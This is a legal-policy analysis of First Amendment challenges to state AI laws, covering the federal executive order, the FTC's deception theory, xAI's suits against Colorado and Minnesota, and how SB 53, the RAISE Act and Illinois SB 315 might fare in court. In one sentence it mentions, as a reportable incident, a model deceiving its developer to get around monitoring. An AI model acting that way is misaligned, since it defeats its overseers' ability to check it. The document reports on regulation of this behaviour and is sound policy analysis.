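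The order relies instead on lawsuits, money and agency statements. It gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The order suggests two grounds for these challenges, interference with interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal regulations. Sokhansanj notes that the Task Force may also use any other legal theory the department devises, which would include free speech.

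States with "onerous" laws on Commerce's list would lose some federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies had to consider making their grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI law while it received the money.

In March 2026 the White House also asked Congress to "preempt state laws that impose undue burdens", according to Proskauer's *What President Trump's AI Executive Order 14365 Means for Employers*. But by June Congress had stalled on AI legislation (Levy, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*).

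### What the agencies have produced

The Justice Department set up the Task Force in a January 9 memo, which it cited to S&P Global Market Intelligence. Most of the other work was late. On April 24, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had not published its review of state laws or its broadband conditions, both due on March 11.

| Step | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
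|---|---|---|
| Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force | January 10 | In place since January 9 |
| Commerce review of state laws | March 11 | No sign of publication |
| Commerce conditions on broadband money | March 11 | No sign of publication |
| Federal Trade Commission statement on deception | March 11 | Proposed text since July 1, no known final version |
| FCC proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce's review | Apparently no deadline yet |
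| Recommendation to Congress | None | Out since March 20 |

Without Commerce's review, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act is on any known federal list of laws to challenge. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* describes a plan in which Commerce would pick laws and then refer them to the Task Force. The Task Force can sue without a referral, but Trump ordered only Commerce to decide which disclosure laws violate the First Amendment, and Commerce doesn't seem to have done so publicly.

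White House officials have also worked informally, calling state legislators and intervening in Republican states to change AI bills they disliked, according to Axios. This informal pressure offers no legal argument that anyone could answer. In November the Justice Department created another AI task force, which *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes as coordinating the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

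### The Federal Trade Commission's deception theory

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. On July 1 it voted 2–0 to propose a policy statement on AI companies that steer their systems toward ideological goals without telling users. It argued that these companies may be deceiving consumers, who expect objective and accurate answers. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory responses could be a violation.

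In its announcement, the FTC accused Colorado of coercing companies into altering their models' output to advance the state's ideological objectives. It called such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". By then Colorado had replaced the law Trump complained about, but PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* reports that the proposal also targets the revised version.

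The argument has a gap because the FTC objects to *undisclosed* goals. A developer could presumably obey both governments by announcing that it had adjusted its model to prevent discrimination, since it would then deceive no one. Colorado's original law required developers to tell the public how they dealt with discrimination, though xAI was attacking that requirement as compelled speech. A policy statement also only describes how an agency means to enforce a statute and isn't a binding rule, so a court would decide for itself whether the statute conflicts with Colorado's.

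The ACLU (2026) replied that the FTC's proposal itself raised significant free-speech concerns and called it "a thinly veiled attempt to preempt state law." Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) opposed it on similar grounds in a joint comment. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, credited the FTC with drawing attention to the free-speech problems of state laws but worried about federal officials deciding which models are accurate.

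These critics are right about the part of the proposal in which the FTC wants to rely on implied promises and on what consumers reasonably expect. In those cases, officials would have to decide whether a model's answers are too ideological, and the Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a government may not interfere with private speech to achieve its own idea of ideological balance. But a developer that advertises a neutral chatbot and secretly slants its answers has lied about its product, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech.

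### xAI's speech claims against Colorado

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, addressed discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. It covered "high-risk" AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, insurance or a place at a school. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which included unintended differences in how a system treats groups such as races or sexes. They also had to tell the public, the attorney general and the businesses using their systems how they evaluated and reduced such discrimination. Those businesses had to write risk policies and assess the systems every year, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains.

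Colorado legislators postponed the state's AI Act from February to June 30, 2026. On April 9, xAI sued Attorney General Phil Weiser in federal court in Colorado. The company raised First Amendment, interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection claims, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

xAI began from the claim that developing a model is expressive, as JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports. Relying partly on *Moody*, it argued that Colorado would make it change Grok's training, its answers and its system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, to fit the state's positions on contested subjects. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* sets out this part of the complaint.

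xAI's First Amendment argument is difficult because Colorado was regulating software that helps decide who gets a mortgage, not what Grok says about affirmative action in a conversation. Antidiscrimination laws have long limited such decisions, even though people make them in words. xAI's best answer is that Grok is a single model with many uses, so retraining it to change lending scores might also change what it says in conversation. A developer might be able to avoid this by adjusting only the version that lenders use. A court would need technical evidence on that point, and the case never got far enough to produce any.

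Colorado had already lost one Supreme Court case about expression and discrimination. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Court held that the state could not use its antidiscrimination law to make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. But Colorado had agreed that the websites were expressive, and it would be very unlikely to agree that a credit score is.

xAI's viewpoint claim was stronger. The law's definition of discrimination excluded the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argued that Colorado was therefore objecting only to the disparities it disliked, and that the state "may not compel [xAI] to speak its own preferred messages" (complaint quoted in PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*). Unlike in its California suit, xAI could identify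 a disputed political question on which the state had taken a side. The ruling in *Chiles*, where Colorado's counseling law had also favored one side, would have helped xAI too. Colorado could answer that widening a pool of applicants is conduct, not the expression of an opinion about diversity.

xAI attacked the disclosure duties separately as compelled speech. This claim has the most bearing on the frontier laws, because SB 53 also makes a developer describe how it manages a risk that the state has defined. Colorado's definition was more contentious than California's, though. A company reporting on "algorithmic discrimination" had to work with a term that treated some race-conscious practices as discrimination and others as acceptable. The Ninth Circuit had a similar objection to the content-moderation categories in *X Corp.*, but Colorado is in the Tenth Circuit, where that decision isn't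 binding.

xAI also claimed that the law burdened the speech of Grok's users. That works better for a chatbot than for a lending tool. When a bank uses Grok to assess applications, the bank is the user, and the person Colorado wanted to protect may never see what the model wrote.

Polis had signed the bill with "reservations" about its effect on innovation. Kiowa County Press' *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* reports that xAI's complaint quoted him approvingly, along with five other leading Colorado Democrats, including Weiser, the defendant. Their comments embarrassed the state, but an official can think a law unwise without thinking it unconstitutional.

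### The federal government's separate claim

On April 24 the Justice Department asked to join the lawsuit as a party. The request was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the executive order, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) based its case on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment. It objected that Colorado required companies to prevent unintentional racial and sex disparities, and that the state excused discrimination meant to advance diversity. Harmeet Dhillon, head of the department's Civil Rights Division, said that laws requiring companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" are illegal. Her words sound like an objection to compelled speech, but the department did not make that legal claim in the announcement.

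Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* attributes a First Amendment argument to both xAI and the department. xAI certainly made one, but the department's announcement mentions neither the First Amendment nor free speech, so the article may have conflated the two positions.

The difference matters outside Colorado because a judge could accept the department's argument without deciding whether Grok's output is speech or whether a state may compel a developer to publish. That ruling would not help a company challenging SB 53, because California's law doesn't require anyone to take account of race or sex.

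### How Colorado changed the law

No judge ruled on either argument. xAI and Weiser jointly asked for a pause, which the court granted on April 27. The order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) suspended all deadlines and protected xAI from enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on a preliminary injunction. It gave xAI until 28 days after Colorado adopted final regulations to request that injunction and, if necessary, rewrite its complaint.

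Colorado repealed SB 24-205 on May 14 and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The original law never took effect. EPIC, a privacy group that defends states' power to regulate AI, says in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the new law drops many of the provisions xAI had challenged and may make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

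Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that in October the lawsuit was still pending and enforcement was still on hold. Weiser's office had scheduled a hearing on the new regulations for October 26. Once the regulations are final, xAI will have to decide whether enough of the old law survives to be worth challenging.

The lawsuit and the federal intervention explain at most part of this result. Squire Patton Boggs attributes the replacement partly to pressure from the Trump administration, but Polis and the technology industry had wanted changes since 2024. A working group that Polis convened published its proposal on March 17, three weeks before xAI sued.

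### A federal filing in Minnesota

The Justice Department played a smaller part in another xAI case that summer. In May, Minnesota banned AI tools that "nudify" people by adding realistic nudity to pictures of them, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. Legislators voted 197 to 1 for the ban, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). xAI sued on July 27, arguing that the law restricts speech because of its content and covers too much speech.

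On August 18 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government comment on a case without joining it. The department took no position on whether the judge should block the law, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*. It cited the executive order and argued that Minnesota's definition of an intimate image was wider than the federal one. It said the state's law would cover, for example, an AI-generated picture of "a shirtless man in a swimming pool", as quoted in Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

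This comparison with a federal statute came closer to a free-speech argument than anything in the Colorado announcement. A court can strike down a law as overbroad if it covers a great deal of protected speech along with the harmful kind, and the man in the pool is a good example of speech that doesn't need to be banned. Attorney General Keith Ellison replied that xAI has no relevant First Amendment interest of its own and can't sue on behalf of its users, according to MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026). He added that the challenger must show a substantial number of bad applications relative to the law's legitimate uses.

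The trial judge, Donovan Frank, refused a preliminary injunction on September 4. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that he relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm. xAI appealed, and a federal appeals court has put the law on hold, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*.

The filing also shows how narrow the order's child-safety exception is. Ellison's motion to dismiss discussed Grok's record of sexual images at length, and one outside estimate put the number depicting children at about 23,000 in 11 days. Trump had told his advisers not to propose overriding state child-safety laws, but that instruction applies only to their recommendation to Congress, so it doesn't stop the Justice Department from criticizing such a law in court.

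### Whether the government can sue over a company's speech

The Justice Department has not sued California, New York or Illinois over their frontier laws. If it did, it would have trouble relying on the First Amendment, because the right to stay silent belongs to the developer. Courts have been reluctant to let the federal government sue a state or city over other people's constitutional rights unless Congress has authorized the suit. In *United States v. City of Philadelphia* (1980), for example, the Third Circuit threw out a federal lawsuit over police brutality for that reason.

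The federal government has a better position when a state interferes with federal law, because that injures the government itself. This may be why the order suggests preemption as a ground for the Task Force's lawsuits and does not mention speech.

The Justice Department could also intervene more easily on equal protection grounds. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general intervene in equal protection lawsuits over race, color, religion, sex or national origin. xAI's complaint against Colorado included an equal protection claim, so the department could join the case. No similar statute covers free speech in general. This probably explains much of the department's choice of claim, although the claim also suited an administration already campaigning against diversity programs.

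The department could still make a speech argument in a company's lawsuit by filing a statement of interest, as in Minnesota, or a brief on appeal. It doesn't appear to have filed anything in xAI's appeal against California, which would have been the natural place to argue that a state can't compel AI developers to disclose information. So far, the order's First Amendment language has led to no known federal lawsuit or brief against an AI disclosure law.

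The administration may have to take a position anyway, because the Supreme Court has asked for its views on the Oregon drug-pricing law. If the government sides with the drug companies, its brief could help AI developers more than anything it has done under the order. The brief would also give food, drug and securities companies a new argument against federal agencies' disclosure requirements.

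## How SB 53 and the RAISE Act would fare in court, duty by duty

No one has yet sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, so any forecast has to rest on rulings about other laws. The duties in the three laws differ enough that a company could successfully challenge one duty and lose on another. If a developer has to report that its model caused a death, it is reporting a fact. Summarizing the risk that a model will help someone kill 50 people is closer to giving an opinion, and the Ninth Circuit has blocked several California laws that required companies to give opinions.

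A challenger also has a practical reason to contest specific duties instead of the whole law. The Supreme Court said in *Moody* that anyone challenging an entire speech law must show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. In *Sanchez*, the climate case, the Ninth Circuit judged each kind of report separately.

### The duties compared

The table shows how a court in the Ninth Circuit would probably see the duties in SB 53, most of which New York and Illinois copied. The last row applies only to Illinois.

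| Duty | Compels speech? | Audience | Facts or judgments | Closest ruling | Probable test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts at release | Yes | Public | Facts | *xAI v. Bonta* (trial court) | *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* |
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Public | Mostly facts about the company's practices | *X Corp.* | Intermediate, with some risk of strict |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Yes | Public | Both | *Sanchez*, on climate-risk reports | Strict, unless the court sees them as product information |
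| File confidential summaries of internal-use risk | Yes | State | Both | *NetChoice v. Bonta* | Uncertain, quite possibly strict |
| Report incidents | Yes | State | Mostly facts | *Stolfi*, on drug prices | Intermediate |
| Make no false statements about risk | No, it restricts speech | Mostly public | Both | *Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* | None for fraud, heightened for some honest mistakes |
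| Follow one's own framework | No, mostly conduct | None | Neither | *Cohen v. Cowles Media* | Little or none |
| Undergo an audit and publish the report | Only the publishing | Public | Both | *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* | Uncertain, possibly strict |

### Basic facts and frameworks

The duty most likely to survive a First Amendment challenge is the duty to publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and the languages it supports. These facts reveal less than the training-data summaries at issue in xAI's lawsuit, and a list of languages is uncontroversial.

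A framework is harder to classify because it describes both what a company does and what it considers dangerous. Both sides can cite *X Corp.*, which concerned content-moderation reports. As Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology noted in its brief against xAI, the Ninth Circuit accepted in *X Corp.* that a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies may be commercial speech. But the court objected to making platforms reveal their "opinions about and reasons for those policies".

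A developer that already has a framework would mostly be publishing an existing policy, which points to intermediate scrutiny. But the duty also requires the company to publish a judgment, the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous, and to justify any material change to the framework. A company that has never had a framework would have a stronger objection, because the state is making it form a policy as well as publish one.

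The Assembly privacy committee wrote, as reassurance, that SB 53 only required developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. That wording is awkward for California because the Ninth Circuit had used the same phrase in *X Corp.* to explain what was wrong with the reports in that case, which made platforms imply a view on whether and how to moderate disputed content. California could answer that people disagree about what counts as misinformation, but everyone opposes mass murder. The disagreement about AI is over how likely a catastrophe is, and a company can describe its precautions without taking a position on that.

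The RAISE Act makes writing a framework more burdensome by requiring developers to describe everything "in detail". According to the Future of Privacy Forum, critics called even SB 53's duties potentially "unduly burdensome". That phrase also appears in the *Zauderer* test, though the critics were worried about innovation. The burden argument is legally weak for the largest developers. In discussing burden in the xAI case, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites recent model or system cards from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI itself.

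### Reports that only the state sees

A company reporting an incident mainly says what happened and when. The closest precedent is *Stolfi*, in which the Ninth Circuit upheld Oregon's drug-price reporting requirement. PhRMA (2026), the drug manufacturers' trade group, complains in its Supreme Court petition that the ruling applies intermediate scrutiny to all "government reporting requirements" that compel "product-specific" information. A developer's account of a death involving its own model fits that description well. Companies also report workplace injuries and dangerous drug reactions to regulators, and a judge who blocked AI incident reports would have to explain how they differ from those reports.

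One type of incident, a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, requires more judgment because engineers can disagree about whether the model's behavior was deception and what it implies. A challenger could attack only the clause covering this type of incident.

The protection *Stolfi* gives incident reports could disappear if the Supreme Court takes PhRMA's case and reverses. States might then need to show what they do with each report, which should be easy for reports of deaths and serious injuries.

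SB 53's requirement to submit confidential summaries of risk from internal use is more legally vulnerable than the summaries' small audience suggests. California would struggle to call them product information, because customers will never see them and a model used only internally isn't for sale. The state could argue instead that government needs information to function. The D.C. Circuit accepted an argument of this kind in *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), when an investment manager objected to telling regulators what it owned. The court treated disclosure to an agency alone as a smaller intrusion than disclosure to the public.

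But a list of shares is plainly factual, and the requirement to assess risks to children failed in *NetChoice* even though the assessments were confidential. California's best argument for distinguishing that case is that SB 53 requires only a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. The law in *NetChoice* also required a plan to reduce each risk, which the judges found troubling too.

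### False statements and broken promises

Governments may punish fraud, but the ban on false statements also covers what a company says about catastrophic risk in debates about AI policy.

After critics accused Nike of using sweatshops in Asia, the company defended its labor practices in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university officials. Marc Kasky, an activist, sued it for false advertising. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court ruled 4–3 that such statements could be commercial speech, because Nike was describing its own operations to potential customers. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question. A developer's account of its own safety practices looks very similar, so California's courts would probably be receptive to SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements. Federal courts would not be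 bound by the *Kasky* ruling.

If the statement isn't commercial, the standard of fault matters. In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the Supreme Court let Illinois sue fundraisers who had allegedly lied about how much of each donation went to charity. It stressed that the state would have to prove the fundraisers knew the statements were false and meant to mislead. SB 53 excuses a false statement only if it was both honest and reasonable. An executive who sincerely but carelessly told a conference audience that the company's model couldn't help anyone make a weapon might therefore break the law. She would have a good First Amendment defense, but it probably wouldn't invalidate the whole ban.

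The duty to follow one's own framework is the least vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) summarizes SB 53 as requiring large developers to "draft and implement" protocols, and the First Amendment applies much more to drafting than to implementing. The closest Supreme Court ruling is *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), in which a source lost his job after two Minnesota newspapers promised him anonymity and then printed his name. The Court held that the newspapers could be liable for breaking the promise because they had chosen to make it.

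A developer would reply that it didn't choose to make any promise, because the state ordered it to write a framework and then made the framework binding. This is a fair point, but it is an objection to the order to write. The duty to implement could raise a separate speech issue if, for example, a framework commits the company to filter its model's answers about pathogens, though the company would then be challenging a filter it had designed itself.

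### The audit in Illinois

A developer doesn't have to say anything when an auditor inspects its files and interviews its staff, but requiring the developer to post the auditor's report on its website raises a speech problem.

In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), the Supreme Court stopped California from making an electric company mail a consumer group's newsletter with its bills. An AI developer could argue that Illinois is likewise making it publish someone else's criticism. The comparison is imperfect because the newsletter came from the utility's political opponents, whereas a developer hires its auditor. Illinois should be able to make the company publish an auditor's finding that it missed a deadline, but a requirement to publish the auditor's opinion of its internal controls would be harder to defend.

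The law firm Akerman calls SB 315 "loosely analogous" to federal securities law because Illinois requires companies to disclose information and lets the public judge it. The analogy fits the framework requirement better than the audit requirement, which has no settled standards yet.

### The risk-assessment summary, argued both ways

Suppose a large developer has tested whether its new model helps people plan a biological attack. Twenty biology graduates worked on planning problems with the model, and another twenty used only a search engine. The group with the model solved a third more of the problems. Two outside specialists reviewed the results, and the developer concluded that its safeguards made the remaining risk acceptable. SB 53 requires the developer to publish a summary of the assessment, the results, and the specialists' role when it releases the model.

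The challenger would start with the *Sanchez* ruling against climate-risk reports and argue that predicting a biological attack is more speculative than predicting a carbon tax. No frontier model has caused such an attack, so the developer must infer the risk from test scores, and calling that risk "acceptable" is a value judgment. Researchers also disagree sharply about whether these risks are serious, and in SB 53 the legislature found only that "there is concern".

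Challengers would next target California's definition of catastrophic risk. It covers 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage but not lost jobs or political manipulation, so a developer that considers job losses or manipulation more urgent still has to write about the risks the state chose. In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit objected to making companies describe their policies in categories the state had picked.

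The challenger could also rely on the part of *Sanchez* about emissions from suppliers and customers. The majority found those emissions too remote from the reporting company because they involved "diffuse third-party conduct", as WilmerHale quotes it. A terrorist who misuses a model is also a third party, and a stranger to the developer.

If these arguments led the court to apply strict scrutiny, California would have to explain why it couldn't get the information in a way that burdened speech less, such as testing models itself once they were on sale or rewarding companies that publish voluntarily. Confidential reporting would be the alternative hardest for California to reject, because SB 53 already lets companies report internal-use risks to the state that way. The challenger would ask why confidential reports aren't also enough for risks at release.

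California would answer that the challenger has misdescribed the document, in which the developer has to report what it did to its own product and what happened. The developer doesn't have to forecast elections, lawsuits or the world's reaction to AI. A result such as one group solving a third more problems than the other is as much a fact about the past as the amount of gas a bakery burned last year.

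The state made a similar argument for its climate-risk law and lost. At the January hearing in *Sanchez*, its lawyer said companies had to report only what they were doing about climate change, not what they thought of climate policy. The lawyer compared this to disclosing supply problems caused by the war in Ukraine without commenting on the war, according to Mondaq's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261*. California would need to show that the AI summary is different, and its best evidence is that the assessment concerns a particular model the company built and sells, whereas the climate reports covered how outside events affected an entire business.

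The Oregon ruling helps California more, because it let a state require companies to explain their own decisions. Sokhansanj and Arnold also mention a case in which the Fifth Circuit, a court not known for favoring regulation, applied *Zauderer* to a securities rule requiring companies to explain why they were buying back their own shares.

To get intermediate scrutiny, California would also have to show that the summary is commercial speech. This is a problem because, unlike most safety labels, which protect the buyer, a weapons assessment mainly protects people who will never use the model. A business choosing an AI system to answer customers' emails may not care how well it explains virology. The investor theory from *Sanchez* would work better. Shareholders have good reason to care whether a company's product could contribute to 50 deaths, if only because the company could be sued.

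Even under strict scrutiny, California would have a better case than it had on climate. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, and only the developer has the results of tests it ran before release. State officials could run their own tests later, but by then the model would be available to everyone. Companies that publish voluntarily can also stop whenever they decide it puts them at a disadvantage, as Anthropic warned when it endorsed the bill. The argument that confidential reports to the state would be enough is harder to answer. California would have to show that outside researchers find mistakes in published summaries that its own officials would miss, and the legislature didn't collect evidence of that.

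Under current Ninth Circuit law, the challenger seems slightly more likely to win on the company's conclusion, and California on the test results. The attorney general could improve California's odds by announcing that a summary of the methods and findings is enough and that no company needs to call a risk acceptable. If a court still found the duty invalid, it could block only that duty, as long as the rest of SB 53 can operate without it.

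### What commentators expected before the climate ruling

In June 2026, Sokhansanj and Arnold advised legislators writing AI transparency laws to ask for facts instead of judgments, tie the disclosures to a product and how the company develops it, and avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. They applied the advice mainly to training data but thought it should hold for other AI disclosures.

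The basic facts at release satisfy all three, and the framework satisfies them fairly well. The risk summary is tied to a product, but it partly requires judgments and uses the state's definition of what counts as catastrophic. *Sanchez* drew much the same line five months later, which makes the advice look sound. The decision also added a limit on disclosures about other people's conduct, which Sokhansanj and Arnold hadn't emphasized.

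They also concluded that AI transparency laws "are not doomed". Sokhansanj had reached a similar conclusion in January, noting that the Supreme Court had recently declined to reconsider disclosure doctrine in a case about graphic cigarette warnings. The nonprofit behind the main brief for California was more worried, writing in Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On* that a First Amendment win for xAI would become a "roadmap" for attacking every state AI transparency law.

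Skeptics of compelled disclosure have written more about social media than about frontier AI. In *The Right Not to Speak*, Calvert (2026) argues that state laws making platforms show "subjective government warnings" about their dangers likely violate the First Amendment. His argument is strongest when the state writes the message, which it doesn't do under the frontier AI laws. Eric Goldman's objection in *The Constitutionality of Mandating Editorial Transparency* (2022) is more relevant to those laws. He argues that officials can't check a publisher's account of its editorial decisions without investigating the decisions, and that publishers will start making choices they expect the officials to like.

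SB 53 could have a similar effect. To decide whether a risk summary is misleading, the attorney general would have to ask how the developer's staff interpreted their tests, and a company that feared that inquiry might write only what no official could dispute. But Goldman was writing about publishers choosing which speech to carry. A company deciding how many biologists to recruit for an experiment isn't making an editorial choice, so his constitutional argument is much weaker here, even if his practical one still holds.

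All of these works predate *Sanchez*, Calvert's by only five days. So do the academic articles on SB 1047 by Salib and his colleagues, by Rozenshtein and by Paradis, which are mostly about model weights and answers. The warning that a win for xAI would endanger every transparency law now looks a little too broad, at least in the Ninth Circuit, because that court has since upheld one compelled public report under intermediate scrutiny and the panel hearing xAI's case can't overrule that decision.

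### New York and Illinois

*Sanchez*, *X Corp.* and *NetChoice* don't bind courts in New York or Illinois. New York is in the Second Circuit, which has long been friendly to disclosure laws. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), it upheld a Vermont law requiring labels on light bulbs that contain mercury. The court applied *Zauderer* even though Vermont wanted to reduce pollution, not to correct misleading advertising. In 2009 it upheld New York City's rule requiring chain restaurants to post calorie counts.

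The mercury case is particularly useful for the RAISE Act because the labels on the bulbs protected the public, not only the buyer. But each buyer could help by disposing of the bulb properly, while a business that reads about a model's weapons risk can do much less to reduce it.

The Second Circuit also limits what disclosures a state can require. In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), it ruled against another Vermont labeling requirement, for milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone, because the state had offered no interest beyond consumers' curiosity. New York could easily name a stronger interest.

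The court has also read *NIFLA* narrowly. In *CompassCare v. Hochul* (2025), it let New York require employee handbooks to mention a law protecting workers' reproductive choices, even though the employers who sued opposed abortion. Later that year, in *Volokh v. James*, it considered a law requiring social media networks to publish a policy on hateful conduct. The court thought the result depended on whether networks had to use the state's definition or could describe their own practices, so it asked New York's highest court how to read the law.

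That distinction would matter for the RAISE Act because a company must describe how it handles catastrophic risk as New York defines it. But a definition based on deaths and dollar losses is less ideological than a definition of hate, and companies decide for themselves what precautions to take. The Second Circuit would probably review the framework under *Zauderer*, and the risk summary is more likely to survive there than in California.

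Illinois is in the Seventh Circuit, which has less case law on compelled disclosure, and that law is less favorable to disclosure requirements. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's list of appeals courts that apply *Zauderer* outside cases of deception includes the Second, Fifth, Ninth, Eleventh and D.C. Circuits but not the Seventh. The best-known Seventh Circuit ruling on compelled labels, *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006), blocked an Illinois law that required a sticker reading "18" on sexually explicit video games. The court applied strict scrutiny because it found that the sticker conveyed a subjective and highly controversial message.

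In that case the seller had to decide which games were sexually explicit and then use the state's label. A developer summarizing a risk assessment also has to apply a definition written by the state, but it can explain the result in its own words and say why it disagrees. Illinois would argue that this makes the summary much less like the label. Because Illinois postponed its framework and audit duties until 2028, the summaries would be the most likely subject of an early lawsuit there.

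### Whether disclosure left the laws more exposed

California may have made a First Amendment challenge easier to start when it gave up SB 1047's limits on releasing models and built SB 53 around published documents. A rule that developers must guard their weights, test their models or keep a working off switch mostly regulates conduct, so a developer challenging such a rule has to persuade a judge that weights, training or a model's answers are speech. A developer challenging SB 53 or New York's rewritten RAISE Act can skip that step, because both laws require it to publish written statements.

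*Sanchez* strengthens this argument because, according to Morrison Foerster, the court counted direct regulation of emissions as less restrictive than requiring climate-risk reports. By the same reasoning, a state that wants safer AI should require companies to take precautions rather than report on them. The industry argued throughout 2024 that mandates were the heavier burden, and they usually are for a business, but a court applying strict scrutiny to compelled speech can find a mandate that compels no speech less restrictive.

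The argument works only against a state that uses disclosure to change how companies behave. Requiring security measures or off switches would not inform the public, if that is the state's purpose. In SB 53's findings, California refers to giving the public accurate information, so it could answer some of the objection based on *Sanchez*. It would then have to defend informing the public as a sufficient goal, which xAI disputes in its case.

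Defenders of disclosure laws first point out that these laws prevent less than SB 1047 would have. SB 1047 could have kept a model off the market, which would look like a prior restraint if releasing a model is speech. SB 53 lets a company release any model its own framework allows, and say whatever else it likes about the model. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology calls disclosure "the lightest touch mode of regulation" available. Its lawyer Ben Rashkovich told Transformer that transparency is the minimum for AI governance and that there is room to go beyond it.

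Disclosure requirements also have their own lenient test, *Zauderer*, with no equivalent for laws that restrict what models may say. But the test has become less reliable since the legislature chose disclosure. Neither Judge Bernal nor the *Sanchez* majority relied on it, even for factual disclosures. A risk summary also may not count as commercial speech, in which case neither *Zauderer* nor *Central Hudson* would help.

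SB 1047 would have made developers publish safety protocols and audit reports, so it was open to a compelled-speech claim, as SB 53 is. Both sides tend to compare the two as if SB 1047 had contained only safety rules. SB 53 as a whole is less exposed than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, because it has no release ban, liability for a model's answers or audit requirement. However, a larger share of SB 53 is certain to face First Amendment review.

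A defeat in court would also affect SB 1047 and SB 53 differently. SB 1047 would have lost its release rule, the provision that most directly kept dangerous models from the public. SB 53 could lose its risk summaries and still require frameworks, incident reports and honesty about both. If the Supreme Court adopted xAI's view of commercial speech, however, the publication requirements in all three state laws would be in serious danger, while a law made up of safety rules would be largely unaffected.

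A law would therefore be safest from a First Amendment challenge if it required developers to secure their weights, test their models and report accidents confidentially, but let them decide what to publish. None of the three states has passed such a law. Senator Gounardes's pending bill to set minimum standards for frameworks would move New York partway toward one, but companies would still have to publish the frameworks.
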